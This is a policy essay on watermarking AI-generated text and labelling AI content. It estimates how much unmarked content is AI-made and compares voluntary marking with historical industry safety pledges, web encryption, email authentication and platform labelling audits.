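Suppose half the posts on a site are AI-made, developers that mark their output produce 70% of those, and 60% of their marks survive editing and copying. Of every 100 posts, 50 are AI-made, 35 started with a mark and 21 still have one. Of the 79 posts without a mark, 29 are AI-made, or 37%. If no developer marked its output, the figure would be 50%, so a reader learns rather little from finding no mark.

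If a is the share of posts that are AI-made, m the share of those that come from marking developers and s the share of marks that survive, then the AI-made share of unmarked posts is

a(1 − ms) / (1 − ams)

The table's figures hold if a is still one half, the site can check for every developer's mark, and no detector wrongly flags human writing.

| AI posts from marking developers | Marks that survive | Unmarked posts that are AI-made |
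|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| 70% | 60% | 37% |
| 100% | 60% | 29% |
| 70% | 100% | 23% |
| 90% | 90% | 16% |
| 100% | 95% | 5% |

At these values, making every mark survive would help more than getting every outsider to mark. Developers should therefore check how well their own marks survive before blaming open-weight models for the scheme's weakness. Even if nearly every developer marks its output, a teacher can't trust that an unmarked essay is a student's own work if editing destroys many of the marks.

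Measuring the total amount of AI content on a site is much easier. Suppose developers who mark their output produce 70% of AI posts, and 60% of those posts keep their mark, so that 42% of all AI posts carry one. A moderator who knows this and finds marks in 21% of all posts can divide 21 by 42 and conclude that half the posts are AI-made. This estimate becomes wrong if users shift to developers who don't mark and the moderator doesn't notice. If the marking developers' share of AI posts falls from 70% to 60% while half of all posts are still AI-made, the site finds marks in only 18% of posts. The moderator who still divides by 42% will report 43% and may think that AI content is declining.

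### Why the people who matter most are likeliest to move

The calculation treats every AI post alike, but people who want to pass off generated text as their own have the strongest reason to avoid a mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues observe that providers often want to offer customers content without any sign of AI, so these people will usually find one that does not mark its output.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 AI posts come from people who want to deceive readers, and that 700 of the 1,000 come from developers that will later mark. Before anyone marks, the deceivers use the same products as everybody else, so 14 of their 20 posts also come from those developers. When marking starts, half of the deceivers using those developers' products switch to an unmarked model and nobody else does. The marking developers lose 7 of their 700 posts, or 1%, but their share of the deceptive posts falls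 from 70% to 35%. A loss that barely shows in their accounts can therefore halve the coverage of the posts that moderators most want to catch. The deceivers who stay also have a reason to rewrite the text until the mark is gone, so fewer than 60% of their marks will survive.

It is uncertain how many deceptive users will switch to unmarked models. Many people cheat on impulse, using whatever assistant is already open, and switching takes some knowledge and effort. Some of the remaining deceptive posts will therefore still carry a mark, at least until detectors are good and common enough to catch people regularly.

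### Whether open-weight rivals make marking pointless for closed developers

The claim can mean that marks achieve nothing while unmarked models exist, or that a closed developer that marks its output will lose its business to those models. The arithmetic above shows that much of the first version is wrong. Marking is almost useless for proving that a person wrote something and weak against determined deceivers, but it still helps to measure AI content and to identify AI posts by people who didn't try to hide their use of AI.

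The second version depends partly on how good the alternatives are. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, find that closed models lead open-weight ones by several months. In their economic model, a developer with a strong AI model earns more by keeping it closed and charging for access, while one with a weaker model gains more from the reputation and wider use that openness brings. An open-weight developer that catches up therefore has a reason to close its next model, which could help the gap persist. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, report that Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 and then released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. This fits the theory, but one company's change is only weak support for it.

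A closed developer's lead over open-weight models helps it most in keeping customers whose work is hard to mark. A business with difficult programming work will pay for the best model, but code carries little of the mark. A student who wants an essay, or a company that wants a thousand product reviews, can manage with an open-weight model that is six months behind.

Self-hosting is a bigger obstacle, at least for the strongest open models. Mistral's *Deployment* lists hardware from a single RTX 4090, a gaming card, up to clusters of four or more H100s, which are data-centre chips. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. At one byte each, the parameters take about 1,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need thirteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Spheron says that running Mistral's models yourself usually costs more per token than buying from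 Mistral, even though Spheron rents out hardware for self-hosting and presumably has an interest in saying the opposite.

But a customer who wants unmarked text rarely has to run a model themselves, because many companies sell access to open-weight models. A small model on a home computer is also good enough for much ordinary prose. Hardware costs mainly discourage large businesses that want a top model under their own control, and few of them would self-host just to avoid a watermark.

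Much AI text reaches people through products that other companies build on a handful of models. Xu and colleagues give the example of Notion, which built its External Agents feature on Claude. Text from that feature should therefore carry Anthropic's mark without any work by Notion. They also argue that a company that switches to another family of models has to relearn some of how to get good results. Notion would therefore have little reason to switch unless a watermark annoyed its customers a good deal. A company like Cursor, which already combines models from several developers, could switch more easily.

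Open-model development is also concentrated. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026, though this figure doesn't measure how much people use them. A lasting mark in Qwen's weights could in principle reach many products at once, but developers make many of the derivatives by further training, the kind of change that current marks survive least well.

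In the earlier example, two closed developers each earned 112 a year if both marked, and a developer that stopped while the other continued earned 110. If joint marking sends customers worth 1 a year from each developer to open-weight models, each earns 111 and still has a reason to continue. If it sends customers worth 3, each earns 109 and does better to stop. Outsiders can therefore break up a standard among closed developers without taking much of the market, because each developer gained only 2 a year from keeping to it before any customers left.

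So far the loss looks nearer to 1 than to 3. The earlier estimate, that a developer marking alone probably loses less than 1% of its customers, covers a period when unmarked open-weight models were already available, so it includes customers who left for them. Better open models could increase the loss.

Openly published tools, by contrast, make it easier for outsiders to start marking. A small company that builds on an open model and sells in the EU can switch on the watermark in vLLM instead of inventing its own. Mistral found that its newer scheme also beat comparable ones on two Qwen models, so the tools are useful beyond the models of the company that published them. But hosts also need a reason to use them. Those with EU customers have one, because Article 50 requires marking, while a host whose customers came to it for unmarked text would lose them by switching the tool on.

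## Comparing the case with earlier voluntary safety standards

AI developers have not been marking text long enough to show whether they will keep doing it. Carmakers, chemical companies, websites and printer makers have faced the same kind of decision, whether to adopt a safety or privacy measure before a law required it, and some of their records cover decades. They behaved very differently from one another.

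### Ford sells safety in 1956

In September 1955 Ford began advertising the safety of its new models on a scale no carmaker had before. Stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way on impact and a safer mirror were standard. Buyers could add padding for $16, or padding and seat belts for $25. Ford devoted a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to safety, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation.

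Demand surprised the company. In the first year, 45% of buyers ordered padding and 11% to 14% ordered belts, depending on the figure used. By comparison, 25% had ordered automatic transmission in its first year. General Motors (GM), which had tried to discourage seat belts, decided within months to offer them as an option too.

Even so, Ford's managers told the public relations department in January 1956 to play down safety, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. Ford kept the features but added no new ones the following year. The industry drew the lesson that "safety doesn't sell". The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, still says the campaign did not increase sales.

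The sales figures hardly support that lesson. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, while the industry's fell by 26.6%. If Ford's sales had fallen at the industry's rate, it would have sold about 25,000 fewer cars. Its market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%, in a year when GM had restyled its Chevrolets and Ford had barely changed its cars. Ford's L, the share of customers that a first mover loses, was probably close to zero. However, buyers who disliked belts could leave them out, so the case is closer to OpenAI's optional mark for business customers than to Anthropic's compulsory one.

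Chevrolet was pulling ahead that winter, and Ford's executives blamed the campaign. Ronan also repeats a claim by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes put people off buying any car. That account is second-hand, but the motive is plausible, since a first mover can annoy its rivals by drawing attention to a problem they share. Some of Ford's senior managers had also come from GM.

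A company can retreat from a safety measure because its managers wrongly believe it is driving customers away. If rivals accept that explanation, they may repeat it for decades. AI developers who cite OpenAI's 2023 survey as a reason not to mark text could make the same mistake.

### GM's airbags and the cheapest way to comply

GM then became the first mover itself, offering airbags on some Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs from the 1974 model year, when federal rules were due to require automatic protection in every new car by the 1976 models. MotorBiscuit, quoting a 1974 *New York Times* report, puts the price at around $200.

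Few people bought GM's airbags. Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt* reports that GM expected to sell 100,000 cars with airbags and made about 10,000. Smith's *Air Bag Update* (1977) counted about 11,000 such cars on the road, including Chevrolets in a fleet trial. GM dropped the option in 1976. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) drew on GM's documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. It found that buyers' fears and doubts had allowed them to dismiss airbags as poor value.

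In January 1977 the US transport secretary, William Coleman, negotiated a deal with carmakers instead of issuing a rule. According to the *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, GM agreed to build 300,000 cars with airbags and Ford 140,000, at an expected price to the buyer of $100 for full front protection. Three insurers promised a 30% discount on medical cover. The deal released the manufacturers if the government made automatic protection compulsory. Five months later Coleman's successor made it compulsory, but the rule would not bind every car until the 1984 models. The manufacturers abandoned the programme, which would have produced several hundred thousand cars with airbags sooner.

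The rule did not bring airbags either. According to Nader in *Is GM Full of Hot Air?*, GM's president told the government that the company would put them in its large 1982 cars, then withdrew the plan. When Nader telephoned to ask why, the president blamed "economics" and estimated a price of around $600 a car at a volume of 200,000. By 1981 nearly all the big manufacturers had chosen to comply by using automatic seat belts.

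NHTSA's 1984 figures show why manufacturers chose automatic belts over airbags. Over a car's life, a full set of front airbags cost the buyer $364 in purchase price and extra fuel and saved $76 to $158 in insurance, for a net cost of $206 to $288. Automatic belts cost only $51. They saved far fewer lives if people disconnected them, but the manufacturer complied with the rule whether or not people did.

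Airbags became standard only after Congress effectively required them in 1991. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke et al., 2004) found that costs then fell sharply and that the effect on sales was negligible. Carmakers had tended to overestimate future costs while they were fighting the rule, and advocates and government had often underestimated them. Mercedes and Chrysler, which moved early in the second round, improved the image of all their cars.

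Some of this also applies to marking. A developer's estimate of what marking will cost is probably too high if the developer is arguing against it. And when a rule allows several methods, companies will tend to choose the cheapest one that qualifies, so the definition of compliance matters as much as the duty to mark.

### Twenty carmakers promise automatic braking

The braking pledge is the best-documented promise of the four industries. In March 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, announced that 20 manufacturers with more than 99% of the US market had promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars (IIHS, 2016). The target was 95% of light vehicles in the production year that began in September 2022, with heavier pickups and vans to follow. NHTSA estimated that a formal rule would take three years longer.

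The manufacturers reported their figures to a public docket every year until they met the target. The table gives the percentage of light vehicles with a system that met the terms of the pledge.

| Production year to August | Toyota | Ford | GM | Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | Jaguar Land Rover | Manufacturers that had reached 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 56 | 2 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
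| 2018 | 90 | 6 | 24 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 92 | 65 | 29 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 2020 | 97 | 91 | 47 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| 2021 | 97 | 96 | 58 | 43 | 60 | 12 |
| 2022 | over 95 | 98 | 73 | 96 | 75 | 15 |
| 2023 | over 95 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 20 |

Some luxury brands adopted automatic emergency braking first. In NHTSA's first report, 99.8% of Tesla's vehicles and 96% of Mercedes-Benz's had the system, while Porsche and Jaguar Land Rover had no qualifying vehicles. By the second year, about half of all the vehicles covered had it, up from less than a third, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*.

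Halfway through the pledge, several companies seemed likely to break it. In IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), an official of Consumer Reports, which helped monitor the pledge, accused GM, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover of letting their customers down and warned that further delay would show the need for mandatory standards. All four met the target. The pledge set no interim milestones, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), so a company could do very little for four years and still keep it.

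The late jumps are also the best evidence that the pledge made a difference. Nearly every manufacturer signed, so there is no comparison group, and the technology was spreading anyway. But in the year of the deadline, GM went from 73% to 98%, Maserati from 71% to 96% and Porsche from 70% to 96%. Growth in demand alone is unlikely to have taken all three just past 95% in the same year.

Anyone copying this measurement would face two weaknesses, which are that manufacturers attested to their own systems' performance and that they could stop reporting once they reached 95%. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) notes that Honda, which had met the target in 2021, fell to 93% the next year because of supply problems. Outsiders know about the drop because Honda kept reporting, while Tesla and BMW sent no new figures.

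The average also hid gaps. In 2023 only 6% of GM's heavier vehicles had automatic braking, but they were such a small part of its whole range that IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) counted GM as already past the threshold. An AI developer that promised to mark 95% of its output could likewise leave out a small product, which might be the one people use to deceive.

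### A low bar for braking and a fight over a higher one

Carmakers kept their promise to install automatic emergency braking partly because it required little. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the Associated Press (2016) that the standard was so low that few if any lives would be saved.

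In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA credits the voluntary pledge with putting automatic emergency braking in about 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022. But it notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, the top speed the pledge covered. The rule, which Congress ordered in 2021, requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to stop for pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA expected it to save at least 362 lives a year at an annual cost of about $354 million.

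NHTSA also explained why publishing safety ratings was not enough. About 65% of new vehicles met the braking tests in its ratings programme. Electronic stability control and rear-view technology had each reached only about 70% of vehicles while the agency relied on ratings for them. The agency doubted that pedestrian braking would spread even that fast, because it protects people outside the car. Output marking has the same problem, since most of the people who benefit are not the developer's customers.

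The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked a federal court to review the stricter rule. The law firm Nelson Mullins reports that the case has been on hold while the government prepares changes. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026) announced a proposal to move the deadline from 2029 to 2031. The agency said that the technology had progressed less than expected and that 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in low light. Safety advocates quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) called the delay unnecessary.

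Eight days after that proposal, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that the manufacturers had met the last part of the 2016 pledge, for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. They therefore completed the pledge three to five years before the compulsory standard is due, but the pledge set a much weaker standard. Light vehicles had met their part three years before the pledge was complete. Both results are to be expected if companies accept standards that their engineers can already meet and contest the ones that need more work.

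### Chemical companies police themselves

The chemical industry created Responsible Care in response to the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. For more than a decade, the association did not require outside audits and had no explicit penalty for members that ignored the codes.

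Factories in the United States have had to report their toxic releases to a public register since the late 1980s, so researchers could compare members with non-members. Andrew King and Michael Lenox did this for about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996 in their 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size and industry. Membership did not speed up improvement, and if anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

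One objection is that companies choose whether to join, so the firms with the worst problems may have signed up and then improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in a 2013 paper covering more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their statistical method relies on factors that influence whether a company joins but should not directly affect its pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of progress. The estimate depends on having found the right factors, which nobody can fully test, but it agrees in direction with the simpler study.

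The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents, estimating in a companion paper that membership cut them by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and can kill its workers, while toxic releases mostly harm the neighbours. The programme seems to have worked where members themselves stood to gain. Output marking is more like accident prevention when it helps a developer detect copying, and more like pollution control when it helps teachers.

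In the mid-2000s the association began to require certification by independent auditors, which made it harder for members that had done nothing to claim they followed the programme. But the auditors certify a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting goals and checking progress, and certification does not limit what a plant may release. Both pollution studies cover only the years before certification, so they don't show whether it helped. For AI, an audit that confirms a developer has a marking policy would be much weaker than one that measures how often the developer's detector finds the mark.

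### Websites ignore Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a one-line message that a browser sent with each request for a web page, asking the site not to track the user. Researchers proposed it in 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission backed the idea in 2010, and the main browsers had added it by the end of 2012.

Sending the Do Not Track signal cost browser makers almost nothing. The websites and advertising companies that received it would have had to give up revenue, and most of them did nothing. Privacy groups and advertisers also disagreed about what the signal meant. Privacy groups wanted companies to stop collecting the data, while advertisers were more willing to stop showing targeted advertisements but keep the data. The dispute got worse in 2012, when Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that the signal no longer expressed a user's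 choice, and some said they would ignore it.

Few large sites had honoured the signal, and Yahoo stopped doing so in 2014 and Twitter in 2017. The web's standards body closed its working group in January 2019, after too few companies had adopted the signal, and Apple soon removed it from its browser. A 2013 California law only required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by saying that it ignored the signal.

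In 2020 a group of publishers, browser makers and privacy researchers launched Global Privacy Control, which is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. The difference was that California's privacy regulations by then required businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request to stop selling a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Colorado has required businesses to honour the signal since 2024, and a California law signed in 2025 requires browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027.

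An invented example shows how much the risk of a settlement can matter to a single site. Suppose a site earns $1 million a year from targeted advertisements, 10% of its visitors send the signal, and an untracked visitor brings in half as much as a tracked one. Honouring the signal costs the site $50,000 a year and brings it almost nothing. If ignoring the signal carries a 10% yearly chance of a $1.2 million settlement, the expected penalty is $120,000 a year, so honouring it becomes cheaper even though the technology is the same.

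Output marking depends less on other companies than Do Not Track did, because the developer that adds the mark usually also controls the detector. Do Not Track needed action from thousands of companies that had no part in designing it. Content Credentials are closer to Do Not Track in this respect, since a platform that strips or ignores them can undo the developer's work.

### Printer makers mark every page in secret

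Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots, nearly invisible in ordinary light, to every page they print. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, decoded the pattern from one Xerox model and found that it contained the date, the time and the printer's serial number. Most of the industry adopted this form of output marking without telling its customers.

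The public record on why they did so is incomplete. Xerox has acknowledged developing the technique to calm fears that people would use colour copiers to forge banknotes. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, acknowledged an arrangement with some manufacturers. The EFF later said that documents it had obtained under freedom of information law suggested a secret agreement between governments and all the major makers of colour laser printers. No published law is known to have required the dots, and nobody has published the text of such an agreement. The firmest conclusion is that governments asked and several companies agreed, but it remains unknown how much pressure governments applied and whether every maker faced it.

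Printers continued to mark pages with codes after the practice was exposed. In 2018, researchers at the Technical University of Dresden examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers, found several kinds of code still in use, and released software that hides the codes.

Printer manufacturers had little to lose by adding yellow dots, which cost almost nothing and did not affect the look of a page. Customers who had never heard of the dots could not object, and those who did object would have struggled to find out which printers did not add them. Gemini's watermark went largely unnoticed for two years for much the same reasons.

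But the printer makers also had an easier task. Only the police needed to read the dots, so the makers never had to offer a public detector or settle arguments about its results. A developer whose mark is meant for teachers and moderators has to do both.

### Scoring the cases

The scores below are judgements. "Visible compliance" means how easily an outsider could tell whether a company was taking part, and "outside measurement" means whether anyone outside the company measured its compliance. The last row covers AI text marks as of December 2026.

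| Case | Visible compliance | Cost to customers | Number of firms | Outside measurement | Threat of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's safety package, 1956 | High | Low, $25 for the options | One | Low | Low | Ford dropped the campaign but kept the features |
| GM's airbags, 1974–76 | High | High, about $200 | One | Low | High, then uncertain | GM dropped them |
| Braking pledge, 2016–26 | High | Low, within the car's price | 20 | Medium, company reports with public yearly tables | Medium | All 20 met a low standard |
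| Responsible Care before certification | Low | Low | Under 200 | Medium, through the pollution register | Medium | Fewer accidents, no gain on pollution |
| Do Not Track | Low | None | Many thousands | Low | Low | Most sites ignored it |
| Global Privacy Control | Medium | None | Many thousands | Medium, through investigations | High, and now law in some states | Gained legal force |
| Printer dots | Low until 2005 | Almost none | A few dozen at most | Low until 2005 | Unknown, but governments asked | Still in use in 2018 |
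| AI text marks | Low | Low so far | A few large developers and many hosts | Low | High in the EU, low elsewhere | Too early to tell |

Government pressure separates the successes from the failures better than any other factor compared here. The braking pledge, Global Privacy Control and the printer dots all had some government pressure behind them, while Ford and the websites that honoured Do Not Track faced little. GM's airbags are the exception. They failed despite government pressure because the law kept changing and buyers disliked the product. Ford's campaign failed despite its high visibility, and low visibility helped the printer makers.

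Seven well-known cases cannot establish a general rule, though. People remember dramatic failures and tidy successes, and a different selection might give different results. The theory of why a threat of regulation changes companies' behaviour needs separate treatment, as do web encryption and email authentication, where most of the pressure came from large platforms rather than governments.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

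Seat belts, airbags and automatic brakes protect the person who buys the car. Even Ford's optional belts had willing buyers, and a carmaker can advertise a better braking score. Most people who pay for an AI model gain nothing from a mark on their own text, so the car cases probably make voluntary marking look easier than it is. Pollution and web tracking are closer matches in this respect, and voluntary action did badly in both.

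Carmakers also cannot remove a feature quickly, because a sensor that is part of a model's design usually stays there until the next redesign. An AI developer can weaken or remove a text mark on its own servers in a day, and customers may never notice. The braking record is therefore weak evidence of how long a developer will keep a mark after meeting its first deadline. But a developer can also add a mark much faster than the seven years the slower carmakers took, so there is less excuse for a distant deadline.

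IIHS can buy a car, drive it at a target and publish the result, but researchers cannot test Claude's mark in that way without Anthropic's help. AI text also has no outside source of data comparable to the pollution register for chemicals. Until it does, a yearly table like the one for braking would consist of developers' own figures, with no independent tests to check them.

Finally, the 20 carmakers that signed the pledge sold nearly every new car in the country. No group of 20 AI developers could cover nearly all AI-generated text, because people can run open-weight models without marking the output. The market for do-it-yourself seat belts in 1956 might be a closer match. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, tested 39 brands that year, and two-thirds failed.

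## Judging whether platforms and large buyers can coordinate adoption

A coordinator is a body, such as a platform, large buyer or regulator, that can make many developers adopt a standard together. It controls something that developers or their customers need, and it withholds that from developers who don't adopt the standard.

In the earlier example of two rivals, each developer earned 8 a year more by not marking, whatever the other did. Suppose a large platform limits the reach of content from products that don't mark, costing each developer that doesn't mark 9 a year. Each developer then earns 1 a year more by marking, whether or not it trusts its rival to mark. Weaker pressure also helps. In the version where joint marking brought a shared gain of 10, a developer had to be 80% sure its rival would mark for marking to be worthwhile. Losing 4 a year by not marking lowers that to 40%.

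A platform that threatens to turn away unmarked content loses almost nothing if both developers mark their output, because it doesn't have to carry out the threat. If either developer refuses, the platform loses the content it turns away and perhaps the people who came for it.

### Web encryption

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and a site needs a certificate to offer it. For years most sites did not offer HTTPS, because they had to buy and install the certificate while their visitors got most of the protection.

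In August 2014 Google announced that its search engine would rank encrypted sites slightly higher, a change that it said affected fewer than 1% of searches. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began offering everyone free certificates that software could install automatically. Google's Chrome browser then began to warn visitors. From January 2017 it showed "Not secure" beside unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and from July 2018 beside every unencrypted page. Let's Encrypt published these figures from Mozilla's data on its Firefox browser:

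| Date | Page loads over HTTPS | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 39% | Free certificates had just become available to everyone |
| End of 2016 | 46% | A full year of free certificates |
| End of 2017 | 67% | Chrome had begun warning about pages that collect data |
| End of 2018 | 77% | Chrome warned about every unencrypted page |
| February 2020 | 81% | The warnings had stayed in place |

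HTTPS use grew fastest in the year the browser warnings began, but free certificates were spreading quickly at the same time, and some hosting companies were turning on encryption for all their customers. The largest sites are better evidence of the warnings' effect because they could easily afford certificates. Google reported that 71 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default in October 2017, up from 37 a year earlier.

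Google also increased the pressure on websites as more of them adopted encryption. When Chrome began warning about every unencrypted page, more than two-thirds of its traffic was already encrypted. If it had done so in 2014, users would have seen the warning on most pages and learned to ignore it, or switched browsers. A coordinator is therefore better at extending a standard that is already widely used than at getting a new one started, and early adoption may depend on something else, such as free certificates.

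### Email authentication

Email senders can put almost any address in the "From" line, and three standards deal with this. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a signature, and DMARC lets the domain's owner specify what the receiving service should do with a message that fails the checks. All three existed by 2012, but many senders never set them up.

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced matching rules for bulk senders that would take effect in February 2024. Anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts had to use all three standards, or Gmail would delay the mail and later reject it. Google reported that its users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC tools, found valid DMARC records on 27.2% of the top 1.8 million email domains in 2023 and on 47.7% in 2025.

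However, only 7.7% of those domains told receivers to reject forged mail. Senders could satisfy the rules with a DMARC record set to take no action against forged mail, and many did only that. Carmakers responded similarly to the low standard for automatic braking.

Google and Yahoo also protected themselves by acting together. If Gmail alone had rejected newsletters and receipts, its users might have blamed Gmail. Bulk senders had little to gain by resisting, since setting up the records doesn't take much work and refusing could cut them off from users of two of the largest mailbox providers.

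In both cases the coordinator could see who had not adopted the standard. A browser can detect that a page is unencrypted, and a mail server can detect that a message lacks a valid signature. An unmarked image may have come from a camera, so a social network can easily act on marks that are present but has trouble penalizing their absence.

### What platforms and device makers promised

Platforms decide whether a mark in a file leads to a label that viewers can see. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported in 2025 that executives at Meta, LinkedIn and Google had promised in 2024 to help users recognise AI-generated content. Google said its search engine would show a file's Content Credentials under "About this image". *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms that say they look for marks in uploaded files, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest,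 TikTok and YouTube. TikTok joined the steering committee of C2PA in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

Some device makers have started to sign photos. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, released in early 2025, attach Content Credentials to pictures edited with AI, and Google's Pixel 10, released later that year, attaches them to every photo taken with its camera app. A missing credential would be as informative as a missing certificate only once nearly all cameras attached them, and people will keep older phones for years.

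### How many marked files the platforms labelled

Auditors can test these promises by generating files, posting them and counting the labels.

| Audit | What the auditors posted | Labelled overall | Best platform | Worst platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% | Pinterest, 55% | Not published for all five |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos, on the same five | Not published | LinkedIn and Pinterest, 67% | Instagram, 14% |
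| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten AI tools, 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% | Instagram, 82% | X, 41% |

In the October 2025 audit, Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. In a smaller test that month, the *Washington Post* posted one video from OpenAI's Sora, with Content Credentials attached, to eight platforms (the AI Incident Database reproduces the report). Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-made, and it did so in a place few viewers would look.

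Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved by March 2026. IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, traced many of the remaining failures to mismatched metadata formats. Meta's generator marked its images as AI-generated in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both but missed Google's version. As a result, files still went unlabelled even though each company could claim to support an open standard.

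By September Instagram was labelling files from OpenAI and Google, so it had probably started to read more kinds of mark. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted 17 files from one account on a single day. That is too few to rank the platforms, and their choice of tools differed from Indicator's. But all four platforms labelled every Gemini file, which shows that they can read marks reliably. TikTok missed OpenAI's files. YouTube says in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that creators cannot remove a label from a video whose C2PA data shows it is fully generated, but it labelled neither OpenAI's video nor the one from xAI's Grok.

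The same researchers also annotated by hand 500 public posts already on the platforms. Among the posts that came up in searches on sensitive subjects such as war and elections, they found 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which carried a platform label. Some of the people who made the deepfakes may have used tools that don't mark their output, or may have removed the marks. An upload test with fresh files cannot capture either case.

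Platforms also often destroy marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still find. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

### What a label costs the poster and the platform

Labels reduce engagement, though estimates of how much vary widely. Carney, Riveros and Tully studied 1.1 million TikTok posts from 8,650 accounts after TikTok introduced its disclosure policy. According to their abstract, disclosure lowers engagement because viewers feel less connected to the creator, not because they think the content is worse. The newsletter Science Says estimates the loss at 7% to 8% of likes.

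Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two online experiments that Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer ran with almost 700 people. Emotional engagement with posts labelled as fully AI-generated was about 46 percentage points lower for emotional content and 27 points lower for factual content. The experiments showed people the label directly, while TikTok's users were scrolling past it, so the smaller figure is the better guide to what a creator loses.

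Many users never notice the label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports over a trillion views of the label on Instagram in October 2024 and about 60 million clicks or similar actions on it, which is 0.006%. Few people click on a notice they have understood, so this figure understates how many noticed it. A platform can partly control the drawbacks of its labels because it decides where to put them. Among the posts Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 40% of Instagram's AI labels appeared only in the post's description.

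When a viewer skips a labelled video, the platform loses much less than the creator does, because the viewer usually watches another video and most of the lost views go to other creators. The platform loses only if labels make people close the app or drive creators elsewhere. It could also gain if labels reassure users who are tired of fake content.

However, unlabelled AI content can be good for business. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found that LinkedIn users' AI-written or AI-edited posts drew more comments and reactions than the same users' other posts. People may use AI for their more promising ideas, which would explain some of the difference.

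Wrong labels are a more immediate problem. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" on photographs that people had only retouched, because some Photoshop tools left an AI marker in the file. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info", according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024). The episode gives platforms a reason to ignore marks they cannot interpret precisely, and developers a reason to record how much of a file AI produced.

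### Punishing content that has no label

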